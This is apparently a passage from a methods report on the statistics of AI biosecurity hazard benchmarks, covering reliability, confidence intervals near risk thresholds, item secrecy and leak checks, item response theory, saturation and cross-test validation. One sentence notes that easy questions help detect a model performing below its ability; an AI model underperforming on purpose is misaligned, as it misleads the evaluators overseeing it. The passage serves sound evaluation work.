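Suppose the evaluator tests only 30 recent models of similar ability, and the standard deviation of their scores is 5 instead of 14. If the item variances still add up to 20, KR-20 falls to 0.20. The test hasn't changed, but the models are so similar that most of the differences in their scores are error. Psychologists have found the same with people. Lee (2026), in *How Reliable Are Psychological Measurements?*, emphasizes that reliability belongs to a particular use of a test, not to the test itself. Of 889 sets of psychological data, 30 to 52 percent had a reliability below the conventional standard of 0.80, depending on the definition. Evaluators should therefore report the models tested and the formula used with any reliability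 figure for a hazard benchmark.

Low reliability also weakens correlations between tests. If the errors in two tests are unrelated, then:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

Since a true correlation can't exceed 1, the observed correlation between two tests is limited to the square root of the product of their reliabilities, although chance can push it higher in a small sample. Prediction 1 for virology troubleshooting requires a correlation of at least 0.80 between multiple-choice and written questions. If their reliabilities are 0.90 and 0.70, the limit is √0.63, or 0.79, so the prediction would probably fail even if both tests measured exactly the same ability. The evaluator should therefore estimate the reliabilities before setting the cut-off. Dividing the observed correlation by the limit estimates the true one, so an observed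 0.62 becomes 0.78. This correction becomes erratic when the reliabilities are low or uncertain, and can produce values above 1.

Attenuation can also make a prediction succeed only because a test is noisy. Prediction 2 requires the virology test to correlate less strongly with a cyber test than with another virology test. A short cyber test with a reliability of 0.40 can't be expected to correlate above √(0.90 × 0.40), or 0.60, with the multiple-choice test, however similar the abilities they measure.

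### A good ranking can leave a threshold undecided

The error in one model's score is σ × √(1 − reliability). For the varied group of models above, that is 14 × √0.09, or about 4.2 points. For the similar group, it is 5 × √0.80, or about 4.5 points. These errors are nearly the same, even though reliability is 0.91 in the varied group and 0.20 in the similar one. The varied group is easy to rank only because its models' scores are far apart.

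If a test happens to contain unusually hard questions, all the models lose points and may fall below a fixed threshold, but their order stays the same, so KR-20 is unaffected. The binomial standard error includes this drop in scores. For a model that scores 47 on the 100-question test, the standard error is 5.0 points and the 95 percent interval runs from 37 to 57. If the threshold is 50, the score doesn't show which side the model is on, even with a reliability of 0.91.

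Reducing the margin of error to 3 percentage points would take more than 1,000 ordinary questions, though fewer would be enough if their difficulty suited models near the threshold. A developer can also treat a model as over the threshold whenever the upper end of its confidence interval is above it. This rule is cautious, but smaller tests trigger safeguards more often because their intervals are wider, so the developer should choose the test size before setting the rule.

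### What secrecy protects and what it costs

Secrecy keeps hazardous material out of circulation and answers out of training data, where they would inflate later scores. According to its published principles, SecureBio withholds some items from all outside organizations, adds marker strings to its tests, checks for leaks, and doesn't give developers the solutions to its private tests. It reports only overall scores so that developers can't find and train for particular questions.

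Outsiders can't check a secret answer key for errors. Such checks can find faults in public tests. In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave a series of models, ordered from weak to strong, 20 attempts at each question in six public benchmarks. They flagged questions on which stronger models did unexpectedly worse than weaker ones. With one series, they flagged 8 percent of the questions in a mathematics test and 56 percent in GPQA, a graduate-level science test. On one benchmark, the share rose from 4 to 28 percent when they used different models. A flag doesn't prove that a question is faulty, but when Hu and colleagues read flagged questions, they found faults in the content or scoring of all six benchmarks.

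Errors in the answer key are particularly damaging in the VCT, where a model has to judge every statement in a question correctly. If 1 percent of the statements were keyed wrongly, about 10 percent of the ten-statement questions would contain at least one error, and a model with perfect knowledge would fail all of those questions. More runs wouldn't reveal the problem, because the same correct answers would be marked wrong every time.

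Secrecy also makes comparisons between models less precise, because an outsider with only two overall scores can't compare the models item by item and has to use the wider unpaired interval. Readers may not even know what the score refers to. Ho and Berg consider benchmarks the only biological evaluations whose published results can be clearly interpreted, because example questions are usually available.

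### Comparing public and private items

An evaluator can publish some of the items, keep the rest private and compare the scores on both. If a model does much better on the public items, it may have seen them in training. Patel and colleagues built this check into GIM, which has 615 public and 205 private problems. Across 47 combinations of model and setting, the two scores correlated at about 0.97. The median gap was 0.13 on an ability scale where the models span roughly 3 units. All 820 problems were still private when the models were tested, so these gaps show how much the two parts differ without any leakage.

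From now on, any model whose scores on the two parts of the test differ by more than two standard errors will be reviewed. This rule may cause many false alarms. The 95 percent intervals for the whole test are about ±0.05, which implies a standard error of roughly 0.06 for the gap between the two parts. The limit would then be 0.12, and about half of the models would exceed it even though none had seen the problems. The standard error is probably too small because its formula counts the marks of several AI graders as separate evidence, when the graders mostly agree about the same answer. A safer limit would be based on the gaps found before publication, 95 percent of which were below about 0.45.

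Leaks are harder to detect in small hazard tests. If a quarter of the 322 VCT questions were private, the gap between the public and private scores of a model scoring around 50 percent would have a standard error of about 6 points, so only a gap of around 13 points or more would stand out. The evaluator also has to choose the private items at random. If the most hazardous ones are private, as with the questions that Li and colleagues held back from WMDP, a gap could reflect their content instead of a leak. Comparing several models helps, because private items that are harder should lower every model's score.

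### What evaluators can publish

Evaluators can reveal most of what readers need to judge precision without revealing any items:

- the number of items and of related sets, along with the number of runs
- separate standard errors for the choice of items and for variation between runs
- the number of refusals, timeouts and unreadable answers, with the score under each way of counting them
- the prompts, tools, time limits and reasoning settings, as far as they don't give away the tasks
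- the difference between each pair of models and its paired standard error
- the reliability of the scores and the models used to estimate it
- the gap between public and private items
- the share of answer keys that independent experts agreed with when they re-marked a sample

Developers have often published much less. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three reports from spring 2025 against the STREAM reporting standard. OpenAI's report on its o3 model at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met no more than 5 of 19 for any test.

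Publishing a table that shows whether each model got each item right, without the questions, would let outsiders calculate almost everything on the list themselves. But a developer that ran the test on its own model and kept a record of the answers could match them to the marks in the table, even if the items were in a different order, and work out which answers were correct. The evaluator can instead give the table to an independent statistician who has no access to the questions and publishes only the results.

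## Finding which questions still separate models

A table of right and wrong answers, with a row for each model and a column for each question, also shows which questions still separate the models. A question that every model solves adds the same amount to every score, so it doesn't help show which model is better. Item response theory, a family of statistical models for analysing such tables, estimates each AI model's ability together with each question's difficulty and discrimination (how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones). An evaluator can then work out how useful a question is for models at any level of ability.

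### The curve for one item

In the two-parameter version, the chance P that a model with ability θ answers an item correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the item's difficulty, the ability at which a model has a 50 percent chance of success. Item discrimination, a, is how steeply that chance rises with ability around that point. It is unrelated to discriminant evidence, which concerns whole tests. Ability has no natural unit, so evaluators usually set the mean across models to 0 and the standard deviation to 1.

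On an item with a = 1.5 and b = 0, an average model answers correctly 50 percent of the time, a model at ability 1 does so 82 percent of the time, and a model at ability 3 does so 98.9 percent of the time. If a were only 0.5, the model at ability 1 would answer correctly 62 percent of the time, so the item would separate it much less sharply from the average model.

This curve falls to zero for very weak models, but a model that guesses among four options is right 25 percent of the time. The three-parameter version adds a guessing floor, c:

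P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The floor c would be 1 divided by the number of options if models guessed at random, but cues in the options can raise it. Models got about half of WMDP's biology questions right from the options alone. Some of that success came from knowledge, but 25 percent is probably still too low a floor for many of those questions.

### How much an item reveals

An item's information measures how much the item helps estimate a model's ability. For the two-parameter curve, it is a²P(1 − P). The product P(1 − P) is largest when P is 0.5, because the result is least predictable then, and is close to zero when success or failure is nearly certain.

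For the item above, the information at ability 0 is 1.5² × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.56. At ability 3, it is 1.5² × 0.989 × 0.011, or about 0.024. It would take about 23 such items to measure a model at ability 3 as precisely as one well-matched item would.

With a guessing floor c, the formula becomes a²(P − c)²(1 − P) / ((1 − c)²P). The floor matters most for weak models, because most of their right answers are lucky guesses.

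| Ability | Information with no floor | Information with a 25% floor |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.10 | 0.013 |
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.024 | 0.018 |

The standard error of a model's estimated ability is 1 divided by the square root of the sum of the information from each item. With 100 items like this one and no guessing, the standard error is 0.13 for an average model but 0.64 for a model at ability 3. An ordinary score interval doesn't show this loss of precision. The model at ability 3 would score about 99 percent, with a binomial standard error of only 1 percentage point, but raising ability from 2.5 to 3.5 would raise the score only from 97.7 to 99.5 percent.

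The addition is correct only if, among models of equal ability, success on one item is independent of success on another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) warns that this assumption can be more problematic for some AI benchmarks. Several questions about the same experiment would probably violate it.

### Saturated tests and stalled ones

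*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) calls a benchmark saturated if the best models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the maximum possible score. If the scores are indistinguishable but not close to the maximum, it calls the benchmark stagnated. In that case, the best models may have hit a limit that later models will overcome, or the test may be too noisy or contain faulty items.

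Their saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the first and fifth models' scores divided by the gap's standard error. An index near 1 means that the gap is negligible. They calculate the standard error using the square root of the number of questions, to keep very large benchmarks from dominating. In Reflection's comparison on the 100-question Human Pathogens Capabilities Test, the top five models scored between 60 and 61 percent. The standard error of that gap is about 22 points, which gives an index of 0.998. Using all 100 questions instead of the square root, 10, would still give 0.98.

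By the index, this test is almost completely saturated, but 39 percent of it remains unsolved. The index takes the best observed score as the ceiling, so evaluators have to look at the score itself to tell whether a test is saturated or has stagnated. A saturated test needs harder questions, while a stagnated one may need only a better model, although it makes sense to check the answer key first.

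Akhtar and colleagues found signs of saturation in nearly half of 60 benchmarks, more often in older ones. Keeping the test data private didn't seem to help, but only four benchmarks were private, so this is weak evidence about private hazard tests. Saturation also removes the differences between scores that later analyses need. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that a saturated benchmark is useless for factor analysis, the usual method for testing whether one general ability explains most scores.

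For biology, the most relevant study is *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* by Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), published by the research institute RAND. They used item response theory and a scheme for classifying tasks to study what AI can do now that it could not do before. Many tasks were no longer informative, but others still separated the models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks theorized to be relevant to real-world risks.

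Some of that concentration is unavoidable, because scores can't rise on tasks that every model already solves. More importantly, the remaining difficult tasks are also the ones thought to matter for harm. That link is based on theory rather than observed harm, so it depends on the threat scenario used.

The finding still gives evaluators a good reason to report difficult tasks separately. Suppose a benchmark has 80 easy tasks and 20 hard ones. Two models both solve all the easy tasks, but the older model solves 4 of the hard ones and the newer model solves 12. The number of hard tasks solved triples, while the total score rises only from 84 to 92 percent.

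### Twenty-nine models and 1,273 questions

In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) fitted two-parameter curves to six safety benchmarks, including WMDP's 1,273 biology questions, which they gave to 29 models. Most WMDP questions hardly separated the models, but a small number separated them sharply. Item discrimination was more uneven on WMDP than on any of the other benchmarks, with a standard deviation 0.97 times its mean, compared with 0.46 times for the most even benchmark.

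The researchers scored a wrong answer on WMDP as safe and a right answer as unsafe, so that all six benchmarks would follow one convention. This does not affect the information formula, because P(1 − P) stays the same when P and 1 − P are swapped. But it gives the highest "safety ability" to the model that knows the least biology. The researchers also describe WMDP as less susceptible to ceiling saturation, because no model had a safety score above 95 percent. To get such a score, a model would have to answer fewer than 5 percent of the questions correctly, far below the 25 percent expected from guessing. Hazard evaluators are concerned about saturation at the other end of the scale, where models answer nearly every question correctly.

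The fitted curves also don't account for guessing. A model with no knowledge still gets about a quarter of the questions right by guessing, so its chance of a "safe" answer should level off near 75 percent, but the fitted curve continues to 100. On hard questions, this probably makes the curve too flat, which could explain some of the low discrimination.

The small number of models is a larger problem. The analysis estimates a difficulty and a discrimination for every question, 2,546 numbers in all, from only 29 right or wrong answers per question, one from each model. When the researchers tested ways to select questions, they held out 10 models, which left 19.

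*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) gives an idea of how stable such estimates are. It divided 102 models into two halves and estimated item discrimination in each. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.61 on average. If the Spearman–Brown formula applies to models as it does to items, estimates from two groups of 29 models would correlate at about 0.47, and those from two groups of 19 at about 0.37. These figures are rough because they come from other questions, but they suggest that a different 29 models would produce a noticeably different list of the best WMDP questions.

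When items are ranked by how well they separate models (their discrimination), the top items are the least trustworthy, because some of them got there by luck. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed eight benchmarks of refusal and truthfulness with up to 192 models. They picked the 25 most discriminating items using half of the models, then re-estimated those items' discrimination with the other half. On two benchmarks, the items kept only 28 and 38 percent of their original discrimination. Adding priors, which pull extreme estimates towards ordinary values, raised this to 68 and 76 percent.

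Spagliardi and colleagues used priors too, but fairly loose ones. Their prior for discrimination allows a standard deviation 1.3 times the mean, more than they found on any benchmark. They also used the program py-irt, which Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) found substantially less accurate than the alternatives in their simulations for *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*. Qu and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about the type of method py-irt uses in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* Across 18,000 simulated conditions, they found that methods fast enough for large benchmarks can give unreliable results about items and rankings when there are few models or their abilities are not normally distributed.

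Estimation error also adds to the spread of the discrimination values, so a benchmark tested on fewer models will tend to look more uneven. WMDP and SafetyBench, the two benchmarks with only 29 models, had the highest figures. But AIR-Bench, with 82 models, came close at 0.92, so a small sample isn't enough to explain unevenness this large. WMDP's items probably do differ a lot in discrimination, though it's uncertain whether WMDP is the most uneven of the six benchmarks.

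Testing more models would make the estimates for each question more precise, and on a public test this is cheap. Spagliardi and colleagues spent about $100 to run 29 models on WMDP and the much larger SafetyBench. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) found in simulations that the uncertainty of item estimates falls with the square root of the number of models, so halving it would take four times as many, or about 116. The same simulations gave more precise estimates when they used each model's probability of a correct answer instead of a single right or wrong mark. An evaluator without access to those probabilities can estimate them by running each question several times. Adding old, weak models is less useful because they fail the hardest questions almost every time, so their results provide little information about how those questions separate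 strong models.

### What solved questions can still reveal

Even if every model solves a question, some may solve it more skilfully than others. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether transcripts of the models' reasoning, messages and tool use show enough of this difference to predict performance on harder questions.

The researchers simulated saturation using past models. For each half-year, they treated a question as saturated if the three strongest earlier models had all solved it. A language model then compared pairs of transcripts in which models had answered such questions correctly. The researchers used these comparisons to predict each newer model's ability on the remaining, harder questions.

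Over 16 newer models and four subjects, the mean squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that gave every new model the average ability of the earlier ones. This is the study's reported 5.3-fold improvement. In cybersecurity, the error fell from 1.39 to 0.26. But the baseline assumes no progress, so it is easy to beat when models are improving quickly. A forecast that continued the recent trend would have been a harder test.

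In cybersecurity, hiding the tool use raised the error from 0.20 to 0.79, and hiding the reasoning raised it to 0.75. Developers of closed models often withhold the reasoning, so an outside evaluator may lose much of the benefit. On coding tasks, for six closed models, the method still beat the baseline even with the reasoning hidden.

The predictions failed most seriously for early 2025, the first half-year in which the study's newer models included some trained to reason at length before answering. Comparisons calibrated on older models underestimated these reasoning models' ability in mathematics by 2.1 to 3.0 units. Hazard evaluators most need warning of such jumps in ability. A low prediction is therefore poor evidence that a new kind of model is safe, although a high one is a good reason to write harder questions quickly. The study included no tests of hazardous biology, so how accurate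 its predictions would be there is unknown.

### How selection can spoil a test

Item response theory can also shorten a test by keeping the most informative items. In adaptive testing, a program chooses each new item to suit the model's ability, as estimated from its answers so far. On WMDP, Spagliardi and colleagues needed 78 adaptively chosen questions to rank held-out models with a correlation of 0.90 to the full test's ranking. But 78 randomly chosen questions reached 0.86, so most of the reduction was possible because ranking models doesn't require all 1,273 questions.

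Selecting the questions that seem most informative can work worse than choosing at random. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Laplace-PSN-IRT*, analysed 29,309 questions from 11 general benchmarks, using answers from only 12 models. The ranking from the 200 questions with the highest estimated information had a correlation of 0.53 with the full ranking, compared with 0.88 for random sets of the same size. At the strongest model's ability level, 88 percent of the questions seemed to provide almost no information. This fell to 6.5 percent once Mandujano Reyes allowed for uncertainty about each question's difficulty, because a question that looks far too easy may be harder than 12 models' answers suggest. Deleting all the questions that first seemed uninformative would therefore have removed many useful ones.

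Keeping only the most informative questions can leave the construct underrepresented. Suppose the production questions in the invented biology test from the coverage table have a discrimination of 1.5 and the acquisition questions 0.5. Because information depends on the square of discrimination, a well-matched production question provides nine times as much information as a well-matched acquisition question. An evaluator selecting for information may therefore drop the whole acquisition row. Yet the acquisition questions may still be good. Item discrimination depends on the ability that most of the items share, and 62 of the test's 100 items concern production. If acquisition is a partly separate ability, its questions will look weak because they are in the minority.

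A simple remedy is to choose a fixed number of items from each row of the coverage table. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found some support for this. Their 25-item test for truthfulness alone reproduced the models' ranking on one truthfulness benchmark with a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.60 for a 25-item test spread over all eight benchmarks.

A question can separate models by something other than the ability it is meant to measure. If stronger models are better at noticing that the longest option is usually correct, a question with that flaw may have excellent discrimination, and so may a question that is hard only because its wording is confusing. Selecting for discrimination would keep both questions. They would also have more influence on the ability estimate, because a correct answer counts in proportion to the question's discrimination. *Position* (2025) points out that two models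 with the same percentage correct can therefore get different ability estimates. A developer who replaces a percentage threshold with an ability threshold could treat those models differently because of a few flawed questions.

Evaluators should therefore look for shortcuts before they select items, and read the most discriminating items as carefully as the least. They should also check for items on which stronger models do worse, as Hu and colleagues did for six public benchmarks. Spagliardi and colleagues require discrimination to be zero or higher, as do Qu and colleagues, so such an item looks merely uninformative in their results. Correlating success on each item with the score on all the others would reveal these items. This requires item-level data, which *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues developers should publish so that others can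 check whether a benchmark measures the intended ability rather than formatting quirks and contamination.

In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks and built smaller tests that agreed better with people's preferences between models. Those preferences gave them an outside standard for selecting items, and hazard evaluators have no equivalent. A biology test that agreed better with the same preferences might simply be measuring something closer to general ability.

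**Deleting solved and unsolved questions.** Researchers often remove questions that every model solves or every model fails, because they can't affect a ranking. But a hazard evaluator also has to judge what a model can do in absolute terms. If every model can complete an essential step of an attack, the question about that step belongs in any account of the risk, even though it doesn't separate the models. A question that no model can solve yet may be the first to reveal a new ability in the next model. Easy questions can also help detect a model that is performing below its ability, for example when it fails them but solves hard ones.

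Keeping every old question is expensive if experts have to mark the answers. An evaluator can instead set aside most of the solved questions, run a sample of them on each new model, and add harder questions to the same rows of the coverage table. If the old and new versions share enough questions, item response theory can put their results on one ability scale, and the developer can carry a threshold over to the new version. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that reproducing the full benchmark with fewer items doesn't show that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment or that the same items will stay informative for future models.

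## Testing whether different hazard tests agree

The questions in a test share a format and their authors' habits. To find out whether a virology score reflects troubleshooting skill and not something peculiar to the test, an evaluator has to compare it with scores from a different test of the same skill. If the models rank similarly on both tests, that is convergent evidence that the scores reflect the skill. Only 35.2 percent of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed compared their benchmark with others on similar subjects.

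Two tests can also agree because they share a method, even if they measure different traits. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) treats every test as a combination of a trait and a method, either of which can produce differences in scores. In one of its examples, schoolchildren rated their classmates. Ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The word-association test's low reliability (0.28) limits that correlation to about 0.48, but 0.13 is still far below the limit. The children were probably rating their overall impression of each classmate.

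Campbell and Fiske describe reliability as agreement between very similar methods and validity as agreement between very different ones, with a continuum in between. Two multiple-choice virology tests by the same authors are close to the reliability end, so agreement between them is weak evidence about what either one measures.

### Two subjects in two formats

A multitrait-multimethod matrix lists the correlations between tests of several constructs, each measured by several methods. The smallest useful matrix has two constructs and two methods. In this example, the constructs are virology troubleshooting and cyber exploitation (turning a software flaw into a working attack), the methods are multiple choice and agent tasks, and the correlations are invented.

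| | Virology, multiple choice | Cyber, multiple choice | Virology, agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, multiple choice | 0.80 | | |
| Virology, agent | 0.70 | 0.60 | |
| Cyber, agent | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.78 |

Campbell and Fiske set four requirements:

- Tests of the same construct in different formats should correlate well above zero. These correlate 0.70 and 0.68, so they pass.
- Those correlations should be higher than the ones between tests that share neither construct nor format. They are, since the latter are 0.60.
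- They should also be higher than the correlations between different constructs in the same format. Those are 0.80 and 0.78, so the matrix fails.
- The constructs should relate to one another in the same pattern whatever the format. Two constructs have only one relation between them, so checking this would take a third, such as chemistry.

Subtraction gives an estimate of the size of the failure if each score is the sum of four independent parts: one common to all four tests, one for the subject, one for the format and one specific to the test. The common part contributes 0.60 to every correlation. Sharing a subject adds 0.09, raising the average to 0.69, while sharing a format adds 0.19, raising it to 0.79. Format therefore explains about twice as much agreement as subject, the construct the tests are meant to measure. A developer who reported only the 0.70 correlation between the two virology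 tests would seem to have good convergent evidence.

Campbell and Fiske discuss a very similar real case, in which people answered verbal and pictorial questions about mechanical and electrical facts. Tests of the same subject correlated 0.61 and 0.51, tests in the same format 0.63 and 0.64, and tests sharing neither 0.49 and 0.45. The psychologist Philip Vernon estimated that 61 percent of the systematic variance was common to all four tests, 21.5 percent came from the format and 11.5 percent from the subject. Campbell and Fiske considered the 61 percent impossible to interpret. It could reflect real competence from working in industry, but it could also reflect the multiple-choice format all four tests shared, or differences in people's motivation and familiarity with tests. The share due to format was therefore at least 21.5 percent and possibly much more. The 0.60 in the invented matrix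 is ambiguous for the same reason.

What counts as a method effect depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. Agent tasks in both subjects require a model to use tools and recover from its own mistakes. Those skills are irrelevant to advising a person about a failed experiment, but arguably part of carrying out a cyberattack.

If the tests' errors are unrelated, unreliability can't explain the failure. The product of the two same-format correlations is 0.80 × 0.78, or 0.62, and the product of the two same-construct correlations is 0.70 × 0.68, or 0.48. Each product involves all four tests once, so unreliability lowers both by the same factor.

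It is harder to rule out that the difference between the two correlations is due to chance. With 30 independent models, the 95 percent interval is about 0.45 to 0.85 for a correlation of 0.70, and about 0.62 to 0.90 for a correlation of 0.80. Showing that the second correlation is higher than the first would take about 100 models. A smaller study can detect a large method effect but often can't determine whether there is a moderate one.

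Marsh et al. extend the matrix with latent correlations, which estimate the relations between the underlying traits instead of the raw scores. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies an adapted version to 56 AI benchmarks.

### What published scores show

Neither of the two most useful reports scores the same models on all four of WMDP, the VCT, the Human Pathogens Capabilities Test (HPCT) and ABC-Bench, but each gives some of these scores. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* gives results for four models, including Meta's Code World Model (CWM). All figures are percentages.

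| Test | Format | gpt-oss-120b | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-Coder | CWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | Choose one option | 86.3 | 86.4 | 83.2 | 78.1 |
| VCT | Mark all true statements | 40.7 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 23.8 |
| HPCT | Mark all true statements | 48.1 | 39.4 | 33.2 | 31.2 |
| BioLP-Bench | Write the answer | 25.0 | 15.9 | 12.5 | 17.7 |
| WMDP cyber | Choose one option | 61.4 | 70.5 | 69.0 | 63.6 |
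| Cybench | Agent tasks | 27.5 | 17.5 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

The VCT, the HPCT and a third test in the same format, the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT), which has 200 questions on routine laboratory work, all rank the four models identically. This is probably not luck, since two unrelated tests would agree 1 time in 24 and three would agree 1 time in 576. But SecureBio modelled the other two tests on the VCT, so their agreement is closer to evidence of reliability than of validity. WMDP's biology questions give the same order, except that the top two models, a tenth of a point apart, swap places.

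The order of the models changes on BioLP-Bench, which requires written answers. A model has to find the mistake in a laboratory protocol that would make an experiment fail. CWM is last on the VCT but second on BioLP-Bench, and the rank correlation between the two tests is 0.4. The change in order could be a method effect, or finding a mistake in a protocol may be a different skill from diagnosing a failed experiment.

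WMDP's cyber questions and Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, rank the models in nearly opposite orders, with a correlation of about −0.95. This correlation may overstate the method effect, because the models solved only 7 to 11 of the Cybench challenges and a few challenges decide the order. Meta also tested the models as agents on ten practice machines, where Llama 4 Maverick completed the largest share of intermediate steps, although it was last on Cybench. Cybench also tests models as agents, so the difference between question and agent formats can't be the whole explanation for the conflicting rankings.

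The *Beam Model Technical Report* compares 13 models. Beam ranks first on the HPCT and joint third on the VCT, but eighth on both the MBCT and World Class Biology, which uses written answers, and eleventh on the two ABC-Bench tasks. Kimi K3, by contrast, leads on the MBCT, World Class Biology and ABC-Bench's DNA-screening task, but scores slightly below Beam on the VCT.

Beam's fall from third on the VCT to eleventh on ABC-Bench is weak evidence of a method effect, because the tests differ in both format and the skill they measure (virology troubleshooting versus DNA design). Beam's DNA-screening rank also depends on consistency, since it rises to fifth when each model is judged by the best of three attempts.

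Scores on the tasks within ABC-Bench don't agree well either. In Liu and colleagues' results for eight models, the rank correlation between scores for designing DNA fragments and for programming a laboratory robot is about −0.35, or about −0.2 without the three models that refused more than half of the fragment tasks. This is a reason to report the tasks separately, though with so few models and some scores at the maximum, it doesn't prove that the two skills are unrelated. On the DNA-screening task, refusals left only four of the eight models with a score.

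The combined evidence from these reports has large gaps:

| Comparison | Models that took both | Result or gap |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology with the VCT or HPCT | 4 | Nearly the same order |
| VCT with the HPCT | 4 in one report, 13 in the other | Same order among the four; Beam near the top of both among the 13 |
| VCT or HPCT with ABC-Bench | 13 | Beam much lower on ABC-Bench, but the construct also changes |
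| WMDP biology with ABC-Bench | 1, across the two reports | Too few for a correlation |
| VCT with an agent test of virology troubleshooting | None | Neither report includes such a test |

The last row matters most because without it nobody can replace the matrix's invented numbers with real ones. Ho and Berg found WMDP largely saturated, so even where its scores exist, they can't help much.

### What a combined index assumes

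In 2026, SecureBio launched a public dashboard with more than a dozen biology measures for models from nine companies. SecureBio runs every test with the same standard procedure and settings, which removes one source of false disagreement. It also combines the scores into a Bio Capabilities Index, using the same method as the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure built from 41 benchmarks.

Epoch AI's method applies the two-parameter curve from item response theory to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. According to Epoch AI, a program uses the scores to estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope (the counterpart of item discrimination), and allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others. Not every model needs to be tested on every benchmark, because Epoch AI links benchmarks through the models tested on several of them. *A Rosetta Stone for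 AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the method, also puts models and benchmarks on a single scale.

The curve assumes that capability has a single dimension, with one number per model, so it would produce an index even if the tests measured unrelated things. Suppose one model scores 80 percent in virology and 20 percent in hacking, a second scores 50 percent in both, and a third scores 20 percent in virology and 80 percent in hacking. If the two tests are equally hard and equally steep, all three models get the same capability estimate. The method also can't give a benchmark a negative slope, so it would hide a test on which more capable models do worse.

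The existence of an index therefore doesn't show that its tests agree. Critics of Epoch's index dispute its assumption that a single axis can describe AI capabilities. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* accepts this assumption "only approximately", and *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* instead fits four abilities per model, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI.

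An evaluator could hide some models' VCT scores, fit the index to the other tests and compare its predictions with the hidden scores. Accurate predictions would be evidence that the tests agree. The other tests should exclude the HPCT and the MBCT, which are near-copies of the VCT, because the shared format alone could make the predictions accurate. If three of the index's tests have the same format and only one uses agent tasks, the index will also give more weight to whatever skill that format rewards.

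### Scores that rise together over time

Two tests will correlate across models from several years even if they measure different abilities, because newer models are better at almost everything. In the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, Cai shows scores rising on every biology test in a chart from SecureBio's dashboard and notes that trends in other fields seem to match.

Release date alone can produce a high correlation between two hazard tests. Suppose three generations of ten models each have average scores of 30, 50 and 70 on both a virology test and a cyber test. Within each generation, scores on each test have a standard deviation of 8, and the two tests are uncorrelated. The variance between generations is about 267 and the variance within them is 64, so the correlation across all 30 models is 267 / (267 + 64), or 0.81.

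To check for this, the evaluator can subtract each generation's average score from its models' scores and correlate the differences. In the example, the correlation falls to zero. A generation might be all the models released within a six-month period, with the start and end dates fixed in advance.

A low correlation within generations can also be misleading, because reliability falls when the models are similar. If scores within a generation have a standard deviation of 8 points and measurement error has one of 5, even two perfectly valid tests of the same ability would correlate at only about 0.61 (1 − 25/64). Subtracting each generation's average also removes real progress in virology along with everything else that improved. The evaluator should report both correlations, with the reliability for each, and be suspicious of a matrix that passes only when all generations are pooled.

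### Families of models

Models from one developer often share training data and methods, so five versions of a model are not five independent observations. The Beam comparison has 13 models but only nine families, with three DeepSeek models, two Kimi models and two GLM models. Even the families may not be fully independent, because developers train on much of the same public text.

Suppose 30 models come from six families of five, and scores within a family correlate 0.7 on each test. The effective number of models for estimating a correlation between the tests is roughly

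30 / (1 + (5 − 1) × 0.7²) = about 10

The 0.7 is squared because a correlation depends on the product of two scores, and models in the same family have similar scores on both tests. With 10 independent models, the 95 percent interval for a correlation of 0.70 is about 0.13–0.92. An evaluator who ignored the families would calculate 0.45–0.85 and greatly overstate the evidence.

The usual remedy is to treat each family as a cluster. The bootstrap then resamples whole families instead of individual models, although with only six families its intervals will be rough. The evaluator can also recalculate the correlation matrix leaving out one family at a time. If the virology tests correlate 0.70 with every family included but 0.35 without one developer's models, the agreement depends mostly on those models.

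Refusals can create this kind of pattern. If one company's models refuse many questions in both virology and cybersecurity, and the evaluator counts refusals as wrong, those models will score low on both tests. The agreement between the tests then reflects the company's safety training. Comparing the matrix with and without the models that refuse heavily would reveal this, though excluding them leaves a smaller sample.

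### Shared authors and shared errors

The best-known biology tests have overlapping authors. Four of WMDP's authors also worked on the VCT, a fifth is the first author of ABC-Bench, and one of the VCT's authors helped write ABC-Bench. Their experience may make the tests better, but they may also share views about which laboratory problems matter or how to write a convincing wrong answer. If so, their tests could agree with one another and still miss the same part of what they are meant to measure.

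Campbell and Fiske found a similar problem in their own data on trainee psychologists. Staff ratings of the trainees' assertiveness correlated 0.71 with teammates' ratings, while the trainees' self-ratings correlated only 0.46 with them. The staff had seen the teammates' ratings before giving their own, which may have raised the first correlation. However, the staff also had other evidence, and both staff and teammates were rating someone other than themselves.

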